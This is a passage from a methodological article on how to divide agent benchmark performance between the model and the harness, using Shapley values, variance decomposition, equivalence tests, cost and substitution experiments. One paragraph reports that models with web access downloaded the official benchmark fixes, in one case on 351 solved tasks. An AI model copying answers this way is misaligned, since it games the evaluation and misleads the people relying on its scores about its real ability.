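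Q contains all the members of r other groups, and T contains t members of i's own group. The sums run over every possible Q and T. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes this as two games, an outer one in which whole groups join "all or nothing" and an inner one in which members join individually.

Suppose the model forms one group and the four necessary parts of a harness form another. In half the orders the harness arrives first and the model completes the system, so the model gets 30 of the 60 points. The four parts split the other 30 equally, getting 7.5 each. Dividing the harness into nine parts would reduce each part's credit but leave the model's at 30. This is because the members' Owen values add up to the Shapley value that their group would get as a single player, which *What Moved the Alarm Score* (2026) derives for groups of two.

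This fix still requires someone to choose the groups, and the choice affects the credit. If somebody divides the harness into two groups, tools and checkers, and both are necessary, the model's credit falls to 20 points. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the method to financial forecasts, recommends fixing the groups before looking at any results and basing them on real relationships among the inputs. For an AI system, the most defensible groups probably follow organisational boundaries, such as the model one company trained and the harness another built, because people want to divide the credit between those companies.

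### What takes the model's place

The formula needs a score for every set, including those without the model. If nothing replaces the model, the score is zero. The replacement could also be a weaker model, as in CapaBench, or a simple script that picks commands at random. This choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

The strong model's share of the credit for the same 60% score depends on the baseline. In the invented scores used earlier, the strong model gets 50% in the minimal harness and 60% in the full one, while the weak model gets 10% and 40%. If the baseline is the weak model in the minimal harness, the strong model adds 40 points in the minimal harness and 20 in the full one. Its Shapley value is the average, 30 of the 50 points gained, or 60%. If the baseline has no model, the strong model adds 50 points in the minimal harness and 60 in the full one,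 so its value is 55 of 60 points, or 92%. If the baseline also has no harness, the model and the harness get half each, because neither scores anything alone.

Yang and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the baseline by replacing Llama3-8B with GPT-3.5-turbo in the robot-cooperation tasks. The values changed, so they checked how many pairs of test models stayed in the same order. The order held for 92% of pairs for reasoning, 86% for action and 72% for planning. For reflection it held for 58%, little better than the 50% expected by chance. They describe the overall consistency as high, at 85%, although a plain average of the four figures is 77%.

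The same thing happens in teams of agents. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for teams of four to six agents, and compared removing an agent with giving it a different model. They scored how evenly credit was spread, with 1 meaning equal credit for all. In PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, teams with a coordinating agent scored 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced the models. Removing the coordinator breaks the team, so the coordinator gets much of the credit under that method, including credit for keeping the system running. Credit also depends on the metric. In a team that answers medical questions, replacing the specialist agent's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethical reasoning score by 0.06.

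### What the average hides

Half of the configurations in Liu's experiment lack the tool-use prompt and, with it, the command for submitting an answer. No developer would use such a harness, yet these configurations supply half the weight in the other components' values. Their influence is easy to remove by treating tool use as permanently present and recalculating the other four values from Liu's table:

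| Component | Shapley value | Value with tool use always present | Smallest and largest single gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.012 | −0.067 to +0.094 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | −0.007 | −0.072 to +0.107 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.044 | −0.104 to +0.063 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.035 | −0.080 to +0.027 |

Memory looks nearly three times as harmful when the average excludes the unusable harnesses. The new values add up to −0.074, the difference between the full harness and tools alone. This column is more informative than the ordinary Shapley values for a developer who has already decided to include tools.

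The last column shows another problem. Reflection's value is almost zero, but its effect in particular harnesses ranged from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. Liu concludes that no single ranking of components can be reliable in general.

This is true in principle, but many of Liu's reversals may be noise. The largest gain from reflection, 0.107, came from adding it to planning, tools and reasoning, with each combination run only once. Over ten random seeds, the same two combinations averaged 0.181 without reflection and 0.170 with it, a small loss. Across seeds, the difference between tools alone and all five components had a standard deviation of about 0.064. With that much variation, 16 single-run differences would include large positive and negative values even if the component did nothing.

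A way to show interactions without averaging them away is to report them separately. The Harsanyi dividend, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the part of a set's gain that remains after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. For a single component it is the add-one effect, and for a pair it is the interaction already described. Tools, reasoning and reflection together raised the score by 0.224. Their separate dividends are 0.237, 0.052 and 0.003. The pairs have dividends of −0.119 (tools and reasoning), −0.075 (tools and reflection) and −0.048 (reasoning and reflection). The dividend of all three is therefore

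0.224 − (0.237 + 0.052 + 0.003) − (−0.119 − 0.075 − 0.048) = 0.174

Liu reports it as +0.175. A positive figure means that the three together do better than the pairs would suggest.

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the components involved. In a harness made of only these three, reflection would get 0.003 − 0.075/2 − 0.048/2 + 0.174/3, which is almost zero. The three sizeable interactions cancel out, so they can't be seen from the Shapley value alone.

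Dividends are hard to measure. This one combines eight noisy scores, and its 95% interval runs from +0.004 to +0.352. Liu singled it out as the largest interaction in the data and calls it exploratory, which is fair, since the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large. Using Liu's ten-seed averages for the four combinations that include tools would reduce the dividend to about 0.09 if the other four scores stayed the same. For the same three components, the dividend is −0.054 with the larger Llama-3.1-70B and about +0.01 on GSM8K. Adding memory to the set gives a four-way dividend of −0.177, which is negative and slightly larger in magnitude than the one Liu called the largest. An experimenter who wants to rely on a dividend should name it in advance and rerun the combinations it uses.

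### Whether the extra runs are worth it

An exact calculation for n components takes 2ⁿ configurations × tasks × runs per task. Five components, 100 tasks and one run per task require 3,200 attempts. Ten components and ten runs per task would require 1,024,000 attempts on the same 100 tasks. The Owen value can require fewer configurations because it never uses those in which two groups of components are both partly present. With two groups of five components, it needs 124 configurations instead of 1,024.

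Experimenters usually reduce the number of configurations they need to test by sampling the orderings. They draw a random order, start from the minimal harness, add the components one at a time and record each gain. After many orders, the average gain for each component estimates its Shapley value, and the error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In Liu's table, the gain from tool use varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.043, so 25 random orders would estimate its value to within about 0.017, ignoring noise in the scores. For ten components, 25 orders require testing at most 227 configurations.

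AgentSHAP's sampling scales less well. It tests about half of all subsets, so eight tools need roughly 130 runs and twenty need more than 500,000. Asking a language model to predict how the team would do without an agent takes much less compute than running the team that way, but Lu and colleagues found that such predictions disagreed with the real outcome in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases.

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different Liu) argue that the additional configurations are worth running. They studied skills, written procedures that an agent follows, and treated each step as a component. For three skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps, they ran every combination of steps (512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions). Many steps tied on leave-one-out effects, but Shapley values separated them, and removing the steps with the highest Shapley values reduced success fastest. The ties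 arose partly because each version was scored on only three tasks, so its score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The removal test also favours the Shapley value, because it averages success over all the versions without the removed steps, much as the Shapley value does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues warn that when every step in a procedure feeds the next, a high value may mean only that the procedure fails without that step.

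Better arguments for the method are that it handles redundancy sensibly and reduces noise by averaging. The test runner and code reviewer that catch the same bugs would get 10 points each instead of nothing. If all 32 scores in a five-component experiment have independent errors of the same size, a Shapley value has about a third of the error of a leave-one-out effect calculated from the same runs. Using all 32 runs for the six leave-one-out configurations would narrow that gap but not close it.

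Lu and colleagues found that leave-one-out ranked agents similarly to the Shapley value across four benchmarks, with average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the kind of change, and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. When they removed or altered the top-ranked agents, the results were similar whichever method had ranked them. Agreement was much worse (0.10 to 0.50) on WorkBench, a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role, which is the redundancy problem again. Similar rankings also don't help someone who wants to divide a gain into shares.

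For improving a system, the choice between removing agents and rewriting their prompts mattered more than whether the effects were averaged into Shapley values. Lu and colleagues compared three methods for choosing one agent's prompt to rewrite. Shapley values based on removing agents led to an average success rate of 44.2%. Shapley values based on rewriting prompts led to 49.1%, and leave-one-out effects based on rewriting led to 48.0% with 79% fewer tokens.

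## Running several models in several harnesses

Most buyers choose between finished harnesses, such as Claude Code and OpenCode, and want to know how much the choice matters for the model they already use. A crossed design addresses this question by running every model in every harness on the same tasks.

### Four sources of variation

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five downloadable models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as calculating risk scores from patient records and resolving insurance denials. They ran the whole grid three times, for 8,025 attempts in all. Their statistical model treats each score as a sum:

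score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect αₘ is model m's average score across the harnesses, minus μ. The harness effect βₕ is harness h's average score across the models, minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of a pair's average after subtracting μ, αₘ and βₕ, and the noise ε is a single run's score minus its pair's average. With only one run per pair, the last two terms can't be separated, so the estimated interaction includes the noise.

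Zhang and colleagues compared minimal and fuller harnesses by running three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each harness.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | +0.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | −0.9 |
| Harness effect | −4.9 | −0.1 | +5.1 | |

The overall average is 58.1. For Kimi K2.6 in the improved harness, adding the two effects to this average gives 58.1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 57.1. The pair scored 59.0, so its interaction is +1.9. Squaring each kind of effect and averaging over the nine cells gives a variance of 16.7 for the harness, 1.8 for the interaction and 0.6 for the model. The harness accounts for about 88% of the variance among these nine averages, and the model for about 3%.

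Wang and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Averaged over their four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and differences between reruns for 18%. The harness mattered most for questions about long patient histories, where its share was 25%, or 40% including the interaction. On data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between reruns accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

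*How good is your harness?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also uses a statistical model to attribute the variation in scores to models and harnesses. It applies the method to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its main result is that picking the best harness helps about as much as picking the best model, which is a comparison of gains rather than shares of the variation. The paper also finds interactions between models and harnesses.

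*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), known as the Corral study, tested each of three models in two harnesses across eight scientific domains, with more than 25,000 runs. It attributes 41.4% of the explained variance to the model and 1.5% to the harness.

### Why the shares disagree

Lewontin's objection, that the shares depend on which cases are in the sample, explains much of the disagreement. Suppose three harnesses have effects of 0, 5 and 10 points, with no interaction or noise. Their variance is 16.7. If three models have effects of 0, 10 and 20 points, their variance is 66.7, which is 80% of the total. If the models' effects are instead 0, 2 and 4 points, their variance is 2.7, or about 14% of the total, although the best harness still scores 10 points more than the worst.

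Zhang and colleagues chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and harnesses that were deliberately different. Ríos-García and colleagues, by contrast, used models ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both of their harnesses were basic loops that differed mainly in how the model called its tools. If switching between two basic loops accounts for only a small share of the variation in results, that is weak evidence of what retries, checkers or memory would add.

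In a larger grid of published scores, the shares vary greatly with the choice of models. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 realistic work tasks, once each. Calculations from their table attribute 51% of the variance to the model, 11% to the harness, and the rest to interaction and noise. Leaving out one model, Qwen3.8-27B, raises the model's share to 71%. Leaving out Gemma-4-31B as well lowers it to 31%, because the eight remaining models have similar averages.

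A factor's share of the variance also depends on what else is in the total. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks and divided up the variance in individual passes and failures. Differences between tasks accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction between model and harness for 0.36%. None of these explained the other 65%. If the total included only the model, the harness and their interaction, the model's share would be 80%.

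The Corral percentages are shares of a different total, which excludes unexplained variance but includes the scope of the task (30.1%). The 41.4% is the share attributed to reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated from separate test questions for each model in each domain. It is therefore not a model effect in the sense of αₘ. Because of these differences, none of the percentages can be compared directly with another.

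### Large gaps for the same model

Some published harness effects are very large when measured in points for a single model. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the standard harness of Scale AI, a data company, and 55.4% in Claude Code. If each score came from one independent attempt at the benchmark's 731 public tasks, the 95% interval for the 9.5-point difference would be about 4 to 15 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the scores did not come from matched runs by one team. Future AGI, a company blog, notes that Scale AI's score is also below all three scores for the same model in a comparison by Augment Code, which ranked its own agent first.

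Zhang and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where o4-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset, changed by nearly 48 points between harnesses. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in HAL's generalist harness. If we treat Sonnet's results as single independent attempts at each task, the interval for the difference is roughly 16 to 52 points, so even 50 tasks are enough to rule out chance.

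A more recent case comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. In November 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% in the standard setup. The perfect score shows that Astra can solve the tasks with suitable support, but a comparison with a model tested only in the standard setup should use the 70.3% score.

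Changing the harness can also reverse the order of two models. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude solved 36 of 63 tasks in the OpenHands harness and GPT solved 31, but in the DSH harness Claude solved 22 and GPT solved 33. Claude went from 5 tasks ahead to 11 behind, an interaction of 16 tasks, or 25 percentage points. With so few tasks, the 95% interval is about 1 to 50 points, assuming independent single attempts. The reversal is also one of many comparisons among 66 configurations.

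### Small gaps and equivalence tests

Other same-model comparisons have found almost no difference between harnesses. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested the common belief that a model does best in its own developer's harness. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 80 private programming tasks twice in its own developer's harness and twice in deepagents, a harness that works with models from many developers.

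METR, a research organisation, compared harnesses by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its tasks at random. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than METR's simple ReAct harness in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex had a longer time horizon than METR's Triframe harness in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, which would normally require a figure below 2.5% or above 97.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

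Such results do not prove that the harness makes no difference, since a small, noisy experiment can easily miss a large difference. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference big enough to matter. The experimenter chooses a margin, such as 5 points, and tests two hypotheses: that the first harness is at least 5 points better, and that it is at least 5 points worse. Rejecting both at the 5% level means that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5.

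*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study from Shandong University, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 445 others. For the larger set, Liu and Han checked whether each 90% interval lay within 2, 3 or 5 points of zero.

| Comparison | Tasks | Runs | Difference in points | Interval |
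|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Anthropic's harness minus deepagents (Arjmandi) | 80 | 2 | −1.25 | −10.0 to +7.5 (95%) |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's harness minus deepagents (Arjmandi) | 80 | 2 | +1.25 | −4.4 to +6.9 (95%) |
| GLM-5.3, mini-SWE-agent minus Pi (Dan and colleagues) | 642 | 1 | −0.9 | −2.8 to +0.9 (95%) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Code minus OpenCode (Liu and Han) | 445 | 2 | −0.2 | −1.8 to +1.4 (90%) |
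| Average of four models, Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent (Liu and Han) | up to 445 | 1 or 2 | +0.2 | −0.9 to +1.2 (90%) |

All five intervals include zero, but the last row rules out an average difference of 2 points for those four models. Arjmandi's experiment cannot rule out a difference of 5 points for either model, even with 90% intervals, and Arjmandi states that the experiment does not establish equivalence. Its tasks were also an unusual mix, because Arjmandi deliberately included every task on which the two developers' own systems had disagreed.

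With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by 2.0 points, with a 90% interval of +0.4 to +3.9. The interval excludes zero but fits within the margin, so Claude Code may well be better with this model, though by less than 5 points.

Liu and Han made 12 comparisons of two harnesses running the same model, and could rule out a 5-point difference in eight of them. Ruling out a smaller difference takes a lot of data. Switching DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from one harness to the other changed about 7.5% of the 445 tasks from pass to fail or the reverse. If the true difference is near zero, the 90% interval from one run of each harness extends about 1.645 × √(0.075/445), or 2.1 points, on either side of the estimate, which is too wide to rule out a 2-point difference. Halving the interval's width would require four times as many tasks.

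Two harnesses could have similar totals but succeed on different tasks, so Liu and Han also counted how many individual outcomes changed. On the 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. Using the two Qwen models, they then looked for tasks on which only one of two harnesses succeeded in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 cases, and the successful harness switched in 7, so there was no sign that one harness was reliably better on particular tasks.

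*BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business software, shows how significance tests can mislead when used alone. Neither of its two harness comparisons on bug fixing was significant, while both of its model comparisons were. The paper suggests that the model matters more, but warns that four comparisons are very few. One effect can be significant and another not even when they differ only slightly in size. Claiming that the model effect is larger requires an interval for the difference between the two effects.

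### Where the large gaps come from

Well-connected harnesses with enough time to finish usually seem to score within several points of each other. Several factors, sometimes in combination, can produce much larger gaps.

A badly connected or stripped-down harness can lose many points. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. HAL's largest gaps are between SWE-Agent, a harness built for repairing code, and a generalist. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the average variance between harnesses is 7.8 times that between models. Without the minimal harness the ratio falls to 3.3, so the weak baseline explains much of the result but not all of it. In Harness-Bench, a harness called Nanobot came last for six of the ten models, and leaving it out reduces the median gap between the best and worst harness from 7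 points to about 4.5.

Many of the remaining points come from attempts that never finish. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that switching from Codex to another harness, Terminus-2, lowered the same OpenAI model's accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points. Raising the budget for each task closed the gap, so Terminus-2 was slower but just as able to solve the tasks. In the medical study, the share of calculation and patient-history questions that received any answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

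Liu and Han traced one of their largest gaps to a similar cause. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. In 34 attempts, the model reached OpenCode's limit on the length of a single response and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. Of those attempts, 33 failed. The model also reached Claude Code's limit 52 times, but Claude Code prompted it to continue. Raising OpenCode's limit increased its successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports this explanation, although the increase could still be due to chance (p = 0.076). The lost points are a real harness effect for anyone using OpenCode as shipped, but they are poor evidence of what the model could do.

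Weaker models tend to depend more on the harness. In Harness-Bench, the score gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 for Qwen3.8-27B, which had the lowest average score. Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and the spread of its scores across harnesses, or −0.67 without Qwen. Dan and colleagues found the same pattern, with gaps of 0.9 and 1.7 points for two strong models and 7.5 for the weaker Inkling. But their strong models scored about 96% or more, which left almost no room for a better harness to help.

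Model strength can't fully explain how much the harness matters. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in a competing harness on SWE-bench Pro, but showed no benefit from Claude Code in METR's test, which used different tasks and a different competing harness. Among very small models, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) found the largest gap between harnesses with the biggest model tested, which had 4.7 billion parameters. With that model, the harness Mingbird beat mini-SWE-agent by 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.96.

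Single runs can create or exaggerate small gaps, but not gaps of 30 or 40 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses in Liu and Han's study finished within 0.2 points on the first run. On the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Averaged over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Hardware can make a difference of similar size. When Anthropic gave agents five times the baseline memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, scores rose by 1.54 points.

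Reporting only the best and worst of many harnesses, or only the most extreme model, also makes the effect look larger. *Harness Effect* (Donahue, 2026) collected 64 pairs of scores from nine benchmarks, each pair for the same model in two harnesses. The largest gap was HAL's 48 points for o4-mini, and the median was about 16. Even the median gap exceeds what most of the matched experiments found, which suggests that public leaderboards often compare harnesses that differ in quality, budget or suitability for the task.

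The mix of tasks can hide an effect as well as inflate one. Arjmandi's average of −1.25 points for Opus 4.8 combines 61 tasks from private code repositories, where Anthropic's harness trailed by 9.0 points, with 19 programming-contest problems, where it led by 23.7. A benchmark with more contest problems would have shown a clear advantage for the same harness. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so the difference needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that effects can cancel, with Kimi doing worse than expected in Codex on one benchmark and better than expected on another.

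Web access is another possible cause, though it gets less attention. Many benchmark tasks come from public repositories, so a model with web access can look up the official solution. Before Liu and Han cut off internet access, 71% of attempts by their DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, it still solved only 237 of them. The 114 lost tasks are about 16% of the original benchmark, which is more than the gap between Opus 4.5's two scores. The published comparison doesn't show that copying caused that gap, but scores from harnesses with different web access can differ by that much without any difference in programming ability.

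### When accuracy stays the same and the bill does not

A harness can be worth its cost with a cheap model but not with an expensive one. In *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?*, Jain (2026) asked coding agents to build a web service for finding products and accepted the result only if it passed all 178 tests. Some agents had only the written brief and basic instructions. The others also had a harness with interface specifications, examples, and tools that tested the code as they worked. Jain ran each combination of model and setup ten times.

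| Model | Harness | Accepted services | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna (cheaper) | No | 3 of 10 | less than with the harness |
| GPT-6 Luna (cheaper) | Yes | 10 of 10 | $0.273 |
| GPT-6 Sol (frontier) | No | 10 of 10 | $0.406 |
| GPT-6 Sol (frontier) | Yes | 10 of 10 | $2.679 |

Luna's improvement is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.003 by Fisher's exact test), though part of it may have come from the extra information in the specifications and examples rather than from the testing tools. The harness could still help or hurt Sol despite the two perfect scores, because with ten runs each the 95% interval for the difference extends to about 28 points in either direction. Jain's result also covers only one service. Still, a team that needed this service would have paid a third less per run for Luna with the harness than for Sol without it, and adding the harness to Sol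 would have cost nearly seven times as much for no visible gain.

Larger studies have found similar differences in cost between harnesses with similar scores. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Upgrading the model changed that token count by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.3. Accuracy varied more in *Pairing Matters* (2026), where the same model's accuracy differed by up to 44 points between lightweight agents, and the tokens charged per solved task differed by a factor of 9 to 18.

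The cheapest harness depends on the model too. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, without a detectable difference in accuracy. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 45 tasks, the average attempt cost only 8% more in the most expensive harness than in the cheapest. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call to the model, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Yet mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps instead of 104 and each step sent the growing conversation again.

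Cost figures need as much checking as scores. Arjmandi first reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness, but later found that the accounting software had counted some of deepagents' tokens twice. The corrected ratio is 1.3 to 1.6 on the recorded usage. Fifty-eight runs on the Anthropic account ended without a usage record, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on which harness was responsible for the unrecorded spending.

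## Replacing the model with a weaker one

Weaker-model substitution tests whether a result depended on having a frontier model. The experimenter keeps the harness fixed, swaps in a less capable model and checks whether the result still holds. The substitute can be a smaller model, an older one, or a program that makes random changes according to fixed rules. Jain's product-search experiment includes a simple test of this kind, in which the cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded as often as GPT-6 Sol when both had the harness.

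### What survival and failure show

If the weaker model gets the same result, the strong model was unnecessary given that harness, those people and that budget. This doesn't show that the harness was responsible for the result. In Jain's experiment, Sol succeeded just as often without the harness, so either the frontier model or the harness was enough. To find out whether the harness made up for the weaker model, the experimenter also has to run the weaker model in a minimal harness.

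| Weak model in the full harness | Weak model in a minimal harness | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The result required neither the strong model nor the full harness |
| Succeeds | Fails | The harness made up for the weaker model |
| Fails | Succeeds | The harness gets in the weaker model's way |
| Fails | Fails | The task may require the strong model, or neither harness suits the weak one |

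Luna usually failed without the harness, which puts Jain's result closest to the second row.

A weaker model's failure is harder to interpret because developers usually tune a harness to the model they built it with. The weaker model may be able to solve the task but run into a response limit, as Qwen3.8-27B did in OpenCode, or write its commands in a format the harness can't read. A failed substitution is good evidence of the strong model's contribution only after somebody has looked at why the attempts failed.

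### Random edits and cheap models in evolutionary search

Some of the clearest model substitutions come from evolutionary search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, an automatic evaluator scores them and the harness puts the better ones into later prompts. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) tried three program generators in FunSearch, a harness of this kind. The task was to construct a large "admissible set", a collection of vectors that gives a bound in combinatorics. A full-sized set has 3,003 vectors.

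FunSearch's usual model, Codey, found a full-sized set in two of five runs. StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, never did, but its sets were large enough to improve on the best bound known before FunSearch. A program that made random edits generated more than 50 million programs, but its sets were all at least 240 members short of full size.

With StarCoder, FunSearch still found the improved bound but not the full-sized set. The original model found that set in two of five attempts and StarCoder in none of five, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The random editor did better than the researchers had expected, which they took as a sign of how much the rest of the harness contributed. They had also adjusted its list of operations so that it could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. It failed even with this help, which strengthens the case that the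 search required a language model.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole programs and normally uses a mixture of small and large models. In 2025 its developers ran ablations on two problems: finding tensor decompositions, which give faster ways to multiply matrices, and kissing numbers, or how many equal spheres can touch a central one. One version removed evolution by giving the model the same initial program every time, and another left out the background information about the problem. Both changes made the results worse on both problems.

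The developers ran a small model by itself only on the tensor problem, where it also did worse than the full system. They averaged the scores over several targets and three runs, and plotted them against the share of the computing budget used. These averages can't show whether the small model would eventually have found any particular algorithm.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compared models on individual problems. Their strong model cost about 15 times as much per input token as their cheap one and 30 times as much per output token. On a problem about autocorrelation inequalities, they ran 50 experiments with the cheap model and 20 with the strong one. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, so if the calls were of similar length, the strong model cost roughly 7 to 15 times as much overall. They beat the published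 bound for a few dollars by using the cheap model across many runs.

The same substitution in the same harness worked less well on a harder problem, constructing Nikodym sets, where the cheap model could not produce the most elaborate constructions. Georgiev and colleagues also found that a search using only strong models sometimes did worse than one that occasionally called a cheap model, perhaps because the cheap model's suggestions were more varied. A strong model can therefore be useful without being the best choice for every call. AlphaEvolve's users can now choose the models and set each one's share of the calls, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.

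*CodeEvolve* (2025) later tested Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model, on AlphaEvolve's benchmark problems. With this model, the full CodeEvolve harness beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles into a square, while a simpler evolutionary search and repeated prompting without evolution did not. The strong models behind AlphaEvolve were therefore not essential for that packing. But the experiment changed the harness as well as the model.

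In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues replaced the language model partway through searches on mathematical problems with Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for tuning numbers. They took 15 programs from the middle of the searches and allowed 24 evaluations to tune each one. For 13 of the programs, tuning matched or beat the best score the original search reached. Much of the later work in these searches apparently required no language model, apart from one call to choose which numbers to tune.

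However, the tuner needed a program to work on, which a language model had already written. Any substitute introduced partway through inherits what the original model has found, so a test of the whole discovery has to make the substitution at the start. This inheritance can matter a great deal. In an AlphaEvolve-style search reported in *DeltaEvolve* (2026), hiding the scores of earlier programs from the model made little difference, but replacing the good programs in its prompt with randomly chosen ones made performance collapse.

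### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

The central question in an April 2026 dispute about security research was how much information the substitute models had received. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, and reported that the model had found serious bugs in widely used software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the harness. Mythos first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Copies of the agent then investigated different files, running the software to test for suspected bugs, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

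Two of the bugs became test cases, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a subtler 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both open-source operating systems. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, responded within days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, gave eight small or inexpensive models the function containing each bug, often with hints. For FreeBSD, Fort explained which data came from the network, and for OpenBSD, Fort suggested a kind of arithmetic behaviour to consider. Each model answered in a single call, without tools. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model".

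Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). For each bug, the models received the whole file containing it and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts per bug. Semgrep then repeated the test, giving the models only the relevant function.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD bug | OpenBSD bug |
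|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | Relevant function with hints | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 fully recovered it |
| Semgrep, whole file | Relevant file | 0 of 40 attempts fully correct | 0 of 40 fully correct |
| Semgrep, function only | Relevant function | 0 of 40 fully correct, most partly | 3 of 40 fully correct, most others partly |

These results are compatible because the tests measured different abilities. Fort tested whether a model can recognise a flaw once somebody has isolated the code. Semgrep's whole-file test also required the model to find the relevant code in the file. The best evidence that this matters comes from within Semgrep's experiment. On the OpenBSD bug, Opus 4.6 named the wrong function in all eight attempts when given the whole file, but identified at least two of the bug's three parts in all eight attempts when given only the function.

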